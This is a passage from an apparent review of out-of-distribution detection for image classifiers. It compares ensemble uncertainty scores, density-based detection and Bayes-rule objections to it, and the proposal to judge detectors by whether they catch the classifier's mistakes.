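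Aldomà and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of familiar images. Images with higher average entropy also tended to have higher mutual information. They attribute this partly to the log M limit on disagreement among M networks.

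They then removed the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Mutual information was the worst score for choosing which images to remove. Average entropy and the maximum softmax probability did better, and the softmax probability multiplied by the true input density did best.

Two features of the experiment weaken it as a test of detection. The networks classified only about 68% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, so ordinary mistakes made up about 26% of the test images and house numbers only 20%. A score had to flag both to do well, and there were already theoretical reasons to prefer total uncertainty for ordinary mistakes. The winning score was also an oracle that cannot be computed in practice, because nobody knows the true density of a photograph. Aldomà and colleagues present its result as an upper limit on what a good density estimate could achieve.

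Another of their tests gives more support to the usual split. They swapped a growing share of the cat and dog labels in the training data, up to half. Average entropy rose and accuracy fell, while mutual information stayed about the same. The two estimates therefore responded differently to noisy labels, though they remained correlated across images.

Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that image densities are very hard to estimate, and that a joint score does not show which source of uncertainty made it low. When the density is multiplied by the label probability, it can also easily overwhelm the label prediction. With ten classes, the logarithm of the top probability is always between −2.3 and 0, but a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so an error of only 0.01 per value in the log density adds up to 31. Small errors in estimating the density can therefore decide the ranking.

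### Why low density is not the same as unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues make an objection that would apply even if the density were exact. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are

P(OOD | x) / P(familiar | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)]

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs. A density model of the training data supplies only p(x | familiar). The odds also depend on where unfamiliar inputs tend to occur.

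In one example, the input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The values −2 and 2 have equal density under the familiar distribution, but the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is about 3,000 times higher at 2. Ranking inputs by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them by value, with larger values treated as more unfamiliar, gives 0.921.

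Ranking by size works only because the unfamiliar inputs are known to lie on the right. If they were equally likely to be centred on −2 or 2, ranking by density would be the best possible method. A density score is reasonable when there is no reason to expect unfamiliar inputs in one place more than another. But whether inputs are evenly spread depends on how they are measured. For example, replacing brightness with its logarithm changes the density at each image but does not change the ratio in Bayes' rule.

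How unfamiliar an input looks also depends on the level of detail in the model. Suppose half the training images are dogs, divided equally among 1,000 breeds, and half are cats, divided equally among 10. A model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks more unfamiliar than every cat. This doesn't help find animals that are neither. The engineer has to decide which differences matter before using density to measure unfamiliarity.

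Experiments show the same conflict between modelling familiar data well and detecting unfamiliar data. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix behind Mahalanobis distance with a generic one, the density model fitted ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, scored by how well it removed noise from an image, was reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist images as unfamiliar but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately without having trained on them.

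Their preferred approach is to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which requires the missing term p(x | OOD). One way to supply it is to add a class for unfamiliar examples. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Outlier exposure similarly depends on the unfamiliar examples used in training.

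In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) propose judging a detector by whether it rejects the network's mistakes, rather than by whether it rejects out-of-distribution inputs. They point out that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary when an image changes gradually. As they brightened CIFAR-10 images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and it was not obvious at which step the images became unfamiliar. Anyone with labelled test data can count the network's mistakes. By this standard, a detector should accept a brightened image of a dog that the network still labels correctly.
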